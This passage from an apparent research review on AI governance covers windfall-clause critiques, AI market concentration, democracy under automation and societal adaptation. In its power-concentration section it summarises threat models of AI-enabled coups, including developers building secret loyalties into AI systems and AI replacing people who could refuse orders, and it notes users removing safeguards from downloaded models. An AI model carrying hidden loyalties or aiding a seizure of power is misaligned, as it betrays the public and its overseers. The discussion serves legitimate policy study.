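O'Keefe and colleagues answered many objections in their 2020 report. Later critics have mostly asked whether anyone could make such a rich company keep its promise, and whether the promise would make competition between AI companies safer or more dangerous.

### Ways around the promise

A signatory could try to earn its profits through another company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earns them. A signatory could also try to pay the money to shareholders before donating it. That would be illegal in the United States, where companies can pay dividends only from what remains after their liabilities, and a binding promise to donate counts as a liability.

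A harder case is a signatory selling the technology to a company that hasn't signed. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. A buyer might offer $2 trillion, but the sale price also counts as profit, so the clause would take two-thirds of it too. Shareholders gain only if the buyer pays more than $3 trillion. This reply works for an independent buyer. If the same people own both companies, they lose nothing by selling at a low price, and somebody would have to prove in court that the sale was fraudulent or in bad faith.

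The drafters of a windfall clause can't list every loophole in advance, and the company will have far more to spend on finding one than they had to spend on closing it. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made this point in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He imagined drafters with $10 million trying to protect $10 trillion, a million times as much, and doubted that any court case had been nearly so unequal. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in 1990, it reportedly spent several million dollars against their £30,000, which is less than a thousand times as much.

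Leike admitted his numbers were made up, and they overstate the incentive under the Centre's schedule. A company that earned $11 trillion in a world economy the size of 2025's would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on escaping the clause. One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since at some point the judge and the evidence matter more than another lawyer.

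Even so, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company this powerful might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help, but the company could try to break those promises too.

### When breaking the contract costs less

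*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, argues that under English law, breaching the clause often wouldn't be expensive enough to deter a company from doing it.

English courts normally award enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. But they don't compensate for losses that seemed too unlikely when the parties signed, or for chances that amount to "remote speculation". This is a serious problem for the windfall clause, because the low probability of a windfall, which helps directors justify the promise under Delaware law, would also help the company reduce the damages in an English court.

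A court can instead order the company to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. It will usually refuse if money would be adequate compensation, if the other side gave nothing in return, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with somebody who acted in good faith. A company might therefore sell unfinished technology to an outsider for a lump sum, before anyone can prove what it will be worth.

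The post warns of "efficient breach", in which breaking a contract costs less than keeping it. Suppose a company owes the $488 billion in the report's 2060 example and a lawsuit would cost it $5 billion. If it has a 60 percent chance of losing and paying in full, breaking the contract costs about $298 billion on average. Keeping the contract is cheaper only if the company's chance of losing is above about 99 percent. This calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation, which could be large.

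The objection is strongest for a breach that happens before the windfall, because once the company has earned the profits, the amount it owes is no longer speculative.

The post suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, although companies would probably push for experts who doubt that AI will advance quickly. It also suggests promising shares instead of cash, because English courts regard some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. American law seems more favorable. An influential summary of it treats promises to charities as binding even if nobody has relied on them. California and New York require that somebody has acted on the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor would meet that requirement.

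### Competitors that don't sign

Investors might prefer companies that haven't signed the windfall clause, since those companies can pay out more of what they earn. The companies most willing to share would then be less likely to beat their competitors. O'Keefe and colleagues said the clause may not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably create perverse incentives. Their best answer was to donate shares instead of cash, which would let a signatory sell new investors shares with an earlier claim on any windfall.

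That protects new investors at the expense of the people who were supposed to benefit. The more money a company raises, the less of the windfall is left to donate. AI companies now raise enormous amounts, so the objection is stronger than it was in 2020. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock market listing and a simultaneous private sale in November 2026. The company also had roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing.

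The effect on innovation is probably less important. Profits that a company is very unlikely to earn add little to its value today, and the schedule never takes more than half of an extra dollar of profit.

### Money that arrives too late

Many workers could lose their jobs long before any company's profits reach 1 percent of world output. Even Alphabet and Nvidia would owe very little under the clause on their current profits.

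The profits might also be spread across too many companies to trigger the clause. If 100 companies each earned 0.1 percent of world output, they would together earn 10 percent of it and owe nothing. A single company with the same total profits would owe 1.8 percent of world output, though workers could be equally badly off in both cases.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause only for windfalls and that other situations need other policies. They also argue that a promise could reassure people long before it pays anything. This second argument seems optimistic, given how little each person might receive.

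### Who decides how to spend it

Elected governments normally decide how to spend such large sums on the public's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that democratic decisions are often more legitimate, and they present the clause as an addition to taxes. A private contract couldn't stop a government from taxing the windfall. They defend the clause mainly on practical grounds, since a company could sign one without waiting for countries to agree on a global tax. If countries did adopt a good global tax, they would let an independent body decide whether it should replace the clause.

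Without such a body, donations under the clause and taxes could add up to more than the company earns, because the donation schedule applies to profits before tax. A company that had already reached the American limit on tax-deductible donations would pay out $1.10 on an extra dollar of profit if it donated half of that dollar and paid 60 percent tax on all of it. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 forum post, raises this problem and proposes applying the clause to profits after tax.

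The post mainly argues that the clause could give chief executives more reason to want to win. Suppose a chief executive owns 10 percent of a company and the clause takes half its profits. The executive's share falls from 10 percent of profits to 5 percent, but they may gain influence over how the company donates another 50 percent. An executive with strong political views might like that trade. Losing would also be worse, because a rival would control a vast fund for causes the executive might oppose.

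A commenter replied that the 2020 designs send the money to an outside trust, which the executive wouldn't control. The post's author answered that managers would in practice have a lot of say over how to set up the trust. One solution is for all the companies to name the same recipients before any of them wins.

### A race with a windfall clause

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), of the research group Modeling Cooperation, used a mathematical model to examine how a windfall clause would affect racing. They began with an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which *n* companies compete to build transformative AI.

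Each company has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety also slows a company down, so the company with the highest *c* − *s* wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every other company gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". If *e* is 0.4, a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

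Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader has to keep overtaking unattractive, so its safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

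Now suppose every company promises to donate a share τ of the prize if it wins. Let *d* measure how much companies dislike the donations, from 0 if a donation is as good as winning the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Signing changes the enmity to

*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

If τ is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.47. The winner gives away half the prize but gains overall because a disaster is much less likely.

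Bova and colleagues found that companies join more readily when competition is more dangerous. With two companies, a μ of 2 and enmity of 0.5, their formulas give an average disaster risk of 23 percent, and both companies would gain by pledging the whole prize if *d* is no more than about 0.42. With five companies, the leader usually has a smaller lead, the risk is 45 percent and the limit on *d* is 0.67. Companies would then sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival's victory.

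The result depends on some strong assumptions. The clause is assumed to take effect only if every competitor signs, so one company can stop it by refusing. The result also requires that there is a single winner, that a disaster hurts all the companies equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. Finally, it requires that the winner always pays, which the legal critics doubt.

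The model also assumes that all the companies feel the same way about the donations. If the winner controlled the fund, it might value donations as highly as its own money, while its rivals disliked them as much as they disliked its profits. Signing would then leave every company's payoff unchanged and would not improve safety. If the rivals disliked the donations more than the profits, safety would fall, a concern raised in the forum post on chief executives.

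Bova and colleagues also concluded that companies would rarely want to leave the pledge after learning who was ahead. Their formulas don't support this very well. In the two-company example, the leader is far enough ahead in 56 percent of races that it would choose full safety without any clause. In those races the pledge only makes the leader worse off, because the leader will owe the money.

### What companies have promised instead

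No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest arrangement was probably OpenAI's cap on its first investors' returns, which the company removed in its October 2025 restructuring (eWeek, *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's board chair (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities* (ICT Business) puts the stake at 26 percent, with a right to more shares if the company's value reaches a milestone. Microsoft got 27 percent (Fortune, 2025).

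Whether a cap or a stake gives the nonprofit more depends on how much the company returns to its owners. Suppose a cap entitles investors to the first $1 trillion and the nonprofit to everything above that. If the company returns $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap but $260 billion from a 26 percent stake. If it returns $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion under the cap but $1.3 trillion from the stake. On these figures, the nonprofit gains from the change if OpenAI is an ordinary success and loses if it earns the kind of windfall the windfall clause is for, although the extra shares would reduce the loss.

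Anthropic's plan is more like the clause in that the commitment can grow with the company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. After a tenfold increase in value, the fund could hold 15 percent of the shares if each rise builds on the last, or 41 percent if each rise is half of the original baseline.

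Outsiders would have little power to make the fund pay out, because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, it doesn't have to give away at least 5 percent of its assets each year, and it can disclose less, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. It can also pay individuals in ways that a charity couldn't, which might help displaced workers. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the plan was more an intention to act later than an action now.

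This is fairly close to the arrangement that *A Windfall Clause for CEO* warned about, although Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, but Zinner notes that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

Other proposals would give shares to the public or the government. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to people. By July it had offered the US government 5 percent of its shares to gain the Trump administration's support, according to UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. In October Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public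 benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected political risk to give companies a reason to sign the windfall clause. That risk now seems to be encouraging companies to share income, but on terms that leave them more freedom than the clause would.

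### Taxes, shares and basic income

Besides inequality, Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* covers education, social and political stability, macroeconomic policy, antitrust, intellectual property, the environment and global governance. Some ways to share AI income relate to several of these areas, and they differ in who pays, when, and who can enforce payment.

| Measure | Who pays | When | Who can enforce it |
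|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Companies that sign | Once profits pass 0.1% of world output | The distributor, in court |
| Tax on profits or capital | Companies or owners within the country's reach | Every year with taxable income | The tax authority |
| Public ownership stake | Whoever buys or gives the shares | At the start, with dividends later | The public fund, as a shareholder |
| Basic income | Whoever funds it, usually taxpayers | At regular intervals | Citizens, if the law gives them a right to it |
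| Predistribution | Governments or donors | Before the profits arise | The new owners, through ordinary property rights |
| International benefit sharing | Richer countries or AI companies | Whenever the agreement requires | Only the parties, if there is a treaty or contract |

Taxes are the easiest option to enforce, but AI could weaken a tax system that relies on wages. Suppose a government taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent. It collects 21 percent of national income if labor's share is 60 percent, but only 18 percent if labor's share falls to 30 percent. To make up the difference, it would have to tax capital income at about 19 percent. That increase is modest, but it may not raise enough if capital can move abroad. Taxing companies is also an imprecise way to reach the rich, since some shareholders aren't wealthy and workers may bear part of the cost. O'Keefe and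 colleagues admit that the windfall clause has the same flaw.

A public stake in an AI company pays whenever the company pays dividends, even if there is no windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a "Sovereign Automation Fund", which would buy shares in AI companies, pay dividends to the public and give people votes they couldn't sell. Buying enough shares would be extremely expensive, and companies often block anyone who tries to acquire even 10 to 15 percent. If the US government took the shares by force, it might have to compensate the company.

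These obstacles largely disappear if a company volunteers the shares, but a small stake doesn't provide much income. Five percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion. If the fund paid out 4 percent of that every year, about 340 million Americans would get roughly $6 each annually.

A basic income is a way to distribute money, so it needs a source such as a tax or a fund. It reaches people quickly and avoids disputes over who deserves help. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that it isn't aimed at the people AI harms and doesn't pay for public goods, which individuals have little reason to buy.

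Predistribution means spreading ownership and skills before profits arise, so that less redistribution is needed afterward. It avoids the clause's worst problem, because people who already own shares don't have to persuade a powerful company to keep a promise. Musk's gift would be a very small example. It is hard to pay for enough shares when most of the public owns few, and to keep poorer people from having to sell theirs early. Training helps in a slow transition, but it would protect few workers if machines could do nearly everything they had learned.

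All these measures could leave out most of the world. Few countries will host a company that earns a windfall, and the rest may have no way to tax it. Poorer countries could also lose the cheap labor advantage that helped others industrialize. The clause's clearest advantage over a national tax is that it could pay people abroad. Companies and richer countries could also share access to AI systems or computing power. They could do this before any windfall, but it might conflict with export controls. The pledges of 2026 guarantee little to people outside the United States, since OpenAI offered its shares to the US government, Musk promised his to American children, and Anthropic has yet to choose its fund's recipients.

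## How AI could concentrate market and political power

Plans to share AI income depend on companies and governments keeping their promises, possibly to people with little power to enforce them. Those people could become even weaker if a few companies come to dominate the AI market, or if the leaders of companies and states no longer need most of the population to work or fight for them. Researchers connected with the Centre have studied the market in some detail. The best-known text on political power by one of its staff is a blog post by Garfinkel, and other organizations have produced much of the later work on that subject.

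### Why the market favors a few companies

Foundation models are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT. Vipra and Korinek argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable ones tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Brookings published the paper, and a GovAI fellowship supported Jai Vipra's work on it.

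The main reason is the one Dafoe gave in 2018, that AI is expensive to develop but cheap to offer to one more customer. If *F* is the cost of training a model, *c* the cost of producing an answer and *q* the number of answers, then

average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more to train. Suppose each answer costs another cent to produce. Including training, a company that sells 100 billion answers spends 1.1 cents on each, while a newcomer that sells 1 billion spends 11 cents. The bigger company can therefore set a price that the newcomer can't match without losing money.

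This advantage is much smaller when each task uses a lot of computing. If an AI agent uses $1 of computing per task, the same two companies spend about $1.00 and $1.10 per task. Vipra and Korinek found running costs hard to analyze. Their argument is probably weaker for agents than for the chatbots of 2023, unless training costs rise as fast as running costs.

The same foundation model can plan a holiday and look for errors in code, so a company that has paid to train one can enter one industry after another at little extra cost. Vipra and Korinek thought that, in the extreme case, AI companies might compete for the entire economy.

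Newcomers also have trouble getting what they need to build a model. Computing power is expensive and scarce, and Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. The big technology companies hold most of the private data people generate online, such as emails and searches. Most engineers who know how to build the best models already work for the market leaders, and they usually want a large raise to join a company that is behind.

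An early lead doesn't guarantee success. Google engineers invented the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to make it a commercial success. Vipra and Korinek expected leaders to hold their position only if they kept spending heavily on products and marketing. They warned that this could change if models learned to improve themselves, because progress would then be fast and sustained, and only companies that invested even more could stay ahead. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so this possibility is much less remote than it was in 2023.

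Companies can also make the market harder to enter. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through its investment in the company. OpenAI gave a few companies early access to GPT-4, including Stripe, a payments company in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. AI companies offered chatbots free or below cost, which can drive out competitors that have less money to lose.

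Vipra and Korinek wanted competition authorities to watch for such tactics and, as a last resort, to break companies up. But they did not think more competition was always better. Companies under less competitive pressure may test their models more carefully, and governments can monitor three developers more easily than thirty. However, monopoly profits can pay for faster development of dangerous systems. So they also recommended regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, quality and access.

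### Three leaders and many followers

Vipra and Korinek predicted a concentrated market for the best models and intense competition among the rest. That describes the 2026 market fairly well. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leading developers in 2023, and the strongest public models still come from those three companies.

The market for frontier models looked more open in October 2024. *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article about Korinek and Vipra's later work, counted at least 14 companies in the market at that time. *Concentrating intelligence*, the journal version of that work (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), describes "fierce competition among the leading players" and says that economies of scale and scope "may" lead to more concentration. This is more cautious than the 2023 paper, and the caution seems justified because three strong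 competitors are not a monopoly.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit the leaders' power further. In 2023 a leaked memo by a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" to keep out such competition. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, citing research showing that small models trained on a leading model's answers could imitate its style on general questions but lacked its range of abilities. Three years later, the best open-weight models are close enough to the leading models to be useful, but still some months behind.

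Those months matter more to some customers than to others. A company that uses AI to sort invoices can switch to an open-weight model if its supplier raises prices. An army looking for flaws in an enemy's software may want the best model available. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a model eight months behind could complete tasks only a quarter as long.

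An open-weight model still needs chips to run on, so it shifts some market power from model developers to the owners of computing power. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of concentration in the industry, treats models as one of several layers, including capital, hardware (such as chips), infrastructure (such as data centers) and data. Nvidia's profit margin of about 60 percent suggests that counting only model developers misses an important part of the industry's market power.

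### From market power to political power

Companies can use large profits to buy political influence. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the European Union to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of the companies that make them. Big companies may also welcome regulation that burdens smaller competitors more. A $10 million safety audit would cost a company with $100 million in sales a tenth of its revenue, but a company with $100 billion in sales only 0.01 percent. Vipra and Korinek's own proposal has the same problem, since utility-style rules and licenses would also have fixed costs.

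A company can also gain power by becoming hard to replace. If thousands of businesses build their products on one model, its developer can ruin them by withdrawing access. A government that relied on the same model for its administration would be similarly vulnerable, although it could pass laws or seize the company's computers.

Korinek and Vipra also discuss how market concentration could lead to an "unprecedented accumulation of power" as AI becomes more transformative. The essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* describes one way this could happen. If valuable production comes to depend on owning chips, models and power plants instead of employing many people, governments have less economic reason to respond to workers. The essay acknowledges that current investment in AI does not show that workers have already become irrelevant.

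The growth models give a rough measure of this loss. In a competitive market, a 1 percent fall in labor reduces output by about 1 percent multiplied by labor's share of income. With a labor share of 60 percent, a strike by one worker in a hundred reduces output by about 0.6 percent. If the share fell to 5 percent, the same strike would reduce output by only about 0.05 percent. Real strikes can do more damage by stopping a port or a power station, but they too do less damage once machines can do the work.

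Workers could lose this leverage even if a hundred AI companies competed fiercely, because it depends on machines being unable to replace them. Breaking up the largest companies would reduce their lobbying power and lower prices, but it would not restore the need for workers.

### Garfinkel's case that democracy may not last

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argued that automation could remove the conditions that allowed democracy to spread. He published the essay on his personal blog, not through the Centre, and warned readers that he hadn't read much about democracy. He defined a democracy as a state whose most important leaders are chosen, at least indirectly, through elections in which a large part of the population can vote and the count is roughly accurate and equal.

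His first premise is that democracy is recent. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred years nearly all of them were dictatorships. Some ancient Greek states came close to democracy, but only for a couple of centuries. Other social trends have risen and disappeared within a few centuries. Europeans began hunting witches in large numbers around 1500, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had nearly stopped by the early eighteenth century. Christianity and Islam, by contrast, have lasted much longer. Two hundred years of growth is therefore weak evidence that democracy will survive for another thousand years.

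Garfinkel argued that democracy spread partly because industrialization made it less threatening to elites. He drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that elites resist democracy less when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from a revolt. Landowners have a lot to fear from voters, since a government can divide a large estate among the people who farm it. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also need educated workers, so they benefit from some things voters want, such as public schools.

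Industrialization also made it riskier for elites to refuse people the vote. Workers in cities could gather and threaten the government, and unrest could interrupt long supply chains. Armies needed large numbers of ordinary men, who could refuse to serve. Elites could have promised better policies instead of sharing power, but people had little reason to trust them to keep such promises once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote was more convincing because it made the promise harder to break. Supporters of the windfall clause face much the same problem when they try to bind a company before it becomes extremely powerful.

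The last premise is that automation may end these conditions. If machines do all the work, strikes have no effect. If machines also fight wars and break up protests, rulers don't have to worry about conscripts refusing to serve or crowds overthrowing them. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. Many voters might live on welfare payments and want much more redistribution, and investors could no longer argue that their wealth came from hard work. Money spent on schools and health care would no longer add to economic growth.

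Garfinkel originally gave an 80 percent chance that, a thousand years from now, a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies than in 2021. He later lowered this to 65 percent and called the number "mostly made-up". The forecast applies only if at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. But he expected democracy to keep spreading over the next few decades, and gave about a 70 percent chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than in 2021.

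### How well the argument holds up

Whether dictatorship is the historical norm depends on which societies one counts. One reader pointed out that, according to some anthropologists, people lived in fairly equal groups and made decisions together for most of human existence, which would make dictatorship the exception. Another reader cited newer research suggesting that many of these early societies were more unequal than that. One can exclude the early societies because they weren't states, but then one could also exclude farming states because they weren't industrial. Nobody in the discussion had a systematic count of how often two-hundred-year trends reverse. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the economic explanation is right.

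That explanation has gaps, as Garfinkel acknowledged. For instance, it can't explain why India has long been a democracy while China remains a dictatorship. Moritz von Knebel of the Forethought Foundation in Oxford doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. His review of research on why democracies arise and survive, *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), cites evidence that countries with heavily armed citizens are not much more likely to be democracies. But this is a weak test, because crowds and strikes can threaten a government without guns. He also cites Acemoglu and Robinson's finding that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to prevent unrest.

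He finds better support for the role of armies. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when governments needed people to fight and pay taxes. If that need was the main reason for the laws, automating armies matters more for democracy than automating offices. In that case, a country that automated its army could lose one of the main protections for its citizens' rights even if it kept most of its jobs. The government would still have some reason to listen to people as long as they had incomes to tax.

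Another objection is that institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. A reader who knew the political science literature told Garfinkel that established democracies tend to reinforce themselves, because parties, armies and people's expectations adapt to them. Garfinkel agreed that this might be important but doubted that it could protect democracy for centuries. Von Knebel cites more worrying evidence that only about one in five democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown. Economic development seems to help prevent the decline from starting, but not to stop it once it has.

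Garfinkel also raised two ways automation could make democracy safer. If the economy becomes much richer, elites may object less to sharing their wealth, since half of an enormous fortune buys nearly everything the whole fortune would. Machines could also count votes and enforce the law in ways that are hard to corrupt, but he noted that a dictator could use the same machines to make a dictatorship permanent.

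Rich countries that don't need many workers may offer a preview of AI's political effects. Von Knebel points to the Gulf states, which became wealthy from oil without becoming democratic. He suggests that this is because oil can't be moved out of a tax collector's reach, so its owners have a lot to fear from voters. Owners of AI may have less reason to abolish elections, because chips and software are much easier to move than an oil field. But voters would then be unable to tax the main source of income, so democracy could survive and still do little for people without work.

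Dictatorships may also lose some of their weaknesses. The Soviet Union struggled to process enough information to run its economy from the center, and von Knebel thinks AI could help a modern dictatorship do so. He considers better decision-making the advantage democracies are most likely to lose. This seems too confident, because a dictator's officials may still have reason to give the AI false figures, though that problem becomes smaller if AI also collects the figures.

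### Seizing power and losing it gradually

Garfinkel explained why elites might stop supporting democracy but said little about how democracy would end. Later researchers describe two routes. A small group could deliberately use AI to take power, or most people could gradually lose influence without anyone planning it. The main works on these routes come from outside the Centre.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined deliberate seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They warned that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them, that developers could build secret loyalties into AI that other people use, and that a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan, but AI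 could remove that need.

Hadshar explained the wider danger in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. She compared advanced AI systems to millions of efficient employees who work around the clock. Today a billionaire who wants more work done has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do it and manage them as the organization grows. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies. This would turn money into power faster, and that power could bring in more money. She said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level, because her argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

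A country could reach this point while still holding elections. In Hadshar's example, small groups within the parties choose the candidates using biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising bigger handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few people decide foreign policy and investment, and they shape what everyone else believes.

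*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors including David Krueger, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, vote and create. As AI takes over these roles, that incentive weakens, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in the others. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to protect voters from them. As in Dafoe's account of value erosion, competition could be enough to cause this, even if no AI system plots against anyone and no human dictator emerges.

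Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk separates the two routes fairly well. Arresting the leaders of a coup may prevent it, but if one company refuses to replace its workers, its competitors can still replace theirs. The routes can overlap, since it is easier to seize power from a population that has lost its economic leverage. Hadshar is mainly concerned that the two would reinforce each other, especially if AI also made it harder for people to understand what was happening. When pressed, she said that deliberate efforts by powerful people worried her more.

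Nearly everyone, including some of today's elites, would have reason to stop power from becoming this concentrated, because they would lose by it. Hadshar acknowledges this but thinks people may fail to coordinate, and she wouldn't count on everyone suddenly becoming sensible. People who relied on biased AI for information might also not notice the danger in time. She expected events to move so fast that journalists and judges would need AI to keep up, even if people learned to distrust it.

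Hadshar argues that a single power controlling the whole world could outlast past tyrannies because it would have no rivals like the countries that conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. Several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world between them, though she was unsure whether this would be technically possible. The claim that concentrated power could become permanent is the most speculative part of the argument. It matters a great deal, because power that can't be reversed is a very different problem from power that lasts twenty years.

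The remedies can also work against one another. Auditors could check AI models for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But the same check would stop a well-meaning company from adding a shutdown mechanism to use if a government misused its models. Government oversight of AI companies restrains them but gives officials more power. Hadshar favors measures that spread power more widely, such as giving several branches of government access to the best AI and building tools that help the public understand events and organize, though those tools could also help plotters organize.

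### The Centre's work on democratizing AI and on states

The Centre has contributed to this debate most directly by examining what it would mean to spread power over AI more widely. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and four co-authors, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits, and giving more people a say in how it is governed.

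These aims can conflict. A company that releases its best model for anyone to download lets more people use and develop AI, but it makes that decision alone, and nobody can reverse it. If the public would have rejected the release because the model could help criminals, the company has made AI more accessible and its governance less democratic. Seger and colleagues therefore argued that wider access should not be confused with democratization, and that democratic governance should help settle the other trade-offs. Open-weight models can also weaken a monopoly without giving citizens any control over what companies build next.

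The Centre has paid less attention to how AI might help someone take or keep political power. Dafoe's 2018 agenda listed surveillance, repression and control of wealth among the factors that could undermine democracy. But none of the 28 publications, reports and working papers that the Centre lists for 2025 has a title about the concentration of political power. The closest are studies of what the public and local American officials think about AI, and a paper on sharing AI's benefits between countries.

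For 2026, GovAI planned a new line of research on how states use AI, including for military purposes. This could help test the arguments of Garfinkel and von Knebel, which depend on how far governments still need people to fight and carry out orders. A useful study would track how many people a government needs for a given task, such as guarding a border or policing a protest, and whether those people can still refuse. For example, if one operator could control a thousand drones instead of one, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order.

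## The framework for societal adaptation

The Centre's researchers have mostly studied one problem at a time, such as displaced workers or the power of a few companies. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and four colleagues propose a general method for reducing the harm from AI once people have it. The four include Markus Anderljung, a researcher at the Centre, and Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford. The account below follows the paper's January 2025 revision.

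### Why controlling models isn't enough

Bernardi and colleagues start from the premise that there are limits to controlling which models people build and use, especially as training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a model with a given ability halved every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in five years and $100,000 in ten. Governments would then have to watch thousands of developers in many countries instead of a handful.

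Control also sometimes fails, because some developers release models without safeguards and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Even when safeguards work, a model that refuses to look for software flaws is less useful to a hospital's security team as well as to criminals, whereas a measure that targets break-ins does not restrict the security team's work.

In the blog post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi compares adaptation to building flood defenses while cutting the emissions that cause climate change. He also points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving all helped, and none required building slower cars. But deaths had risen for decades before 1970, and the cause of a car crash is much more obvious than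 the causes of many harms AI might do.

Bernardi and his colleagues worried that readers would take the paper as a reason to relax controls on AI. They don't think better adaptation should leave developers free to release risky systems.

### From development to impact

The framework divides the path to harm into five steps. The table applies these steps to an example from Bernardi's post, in which an AI system writes convincing scam emails aimed at particular people.

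| Step | What happens | Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes persuasive personal messages | Change the capability | Train the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | More developers and users get the capability | Limit its spread | Check customers' identities |
| Use | A criminal sends scam emails | Avoid | Enforce fraud laws visibly |
| Initial harm | Somebody gives away a password | Defend | Improve spam filters |
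| Impact | The criminal empties the victim's account | Remedy | Insure or compensate victims |

Only the last three kinds of measure count as adaptation. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, although people could still carry it out. Defense stops the use from causing the initial harm. Remedies reduce the damage that follows.

Several imperfect measures can together prevent most of a harm. Suppose criminals would send 100,000 scam emails, one in a hundred would work, and each victim would lose $1,000. The total loss would be $1 million. If law enforcement deters a fifth of the emails, filters stop half of the successful ones, and banks recover 40 percent of the stolen money, the loss falls to $240,000. But if the model then spreads and criminals send five times as many emails, the loss rises to $1.2 million. Society has adapted, because the loss would otherwise have been $5 million,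 but the loss is still higher than the original $1 million. This is why the definition refers to a given level of diffusion.

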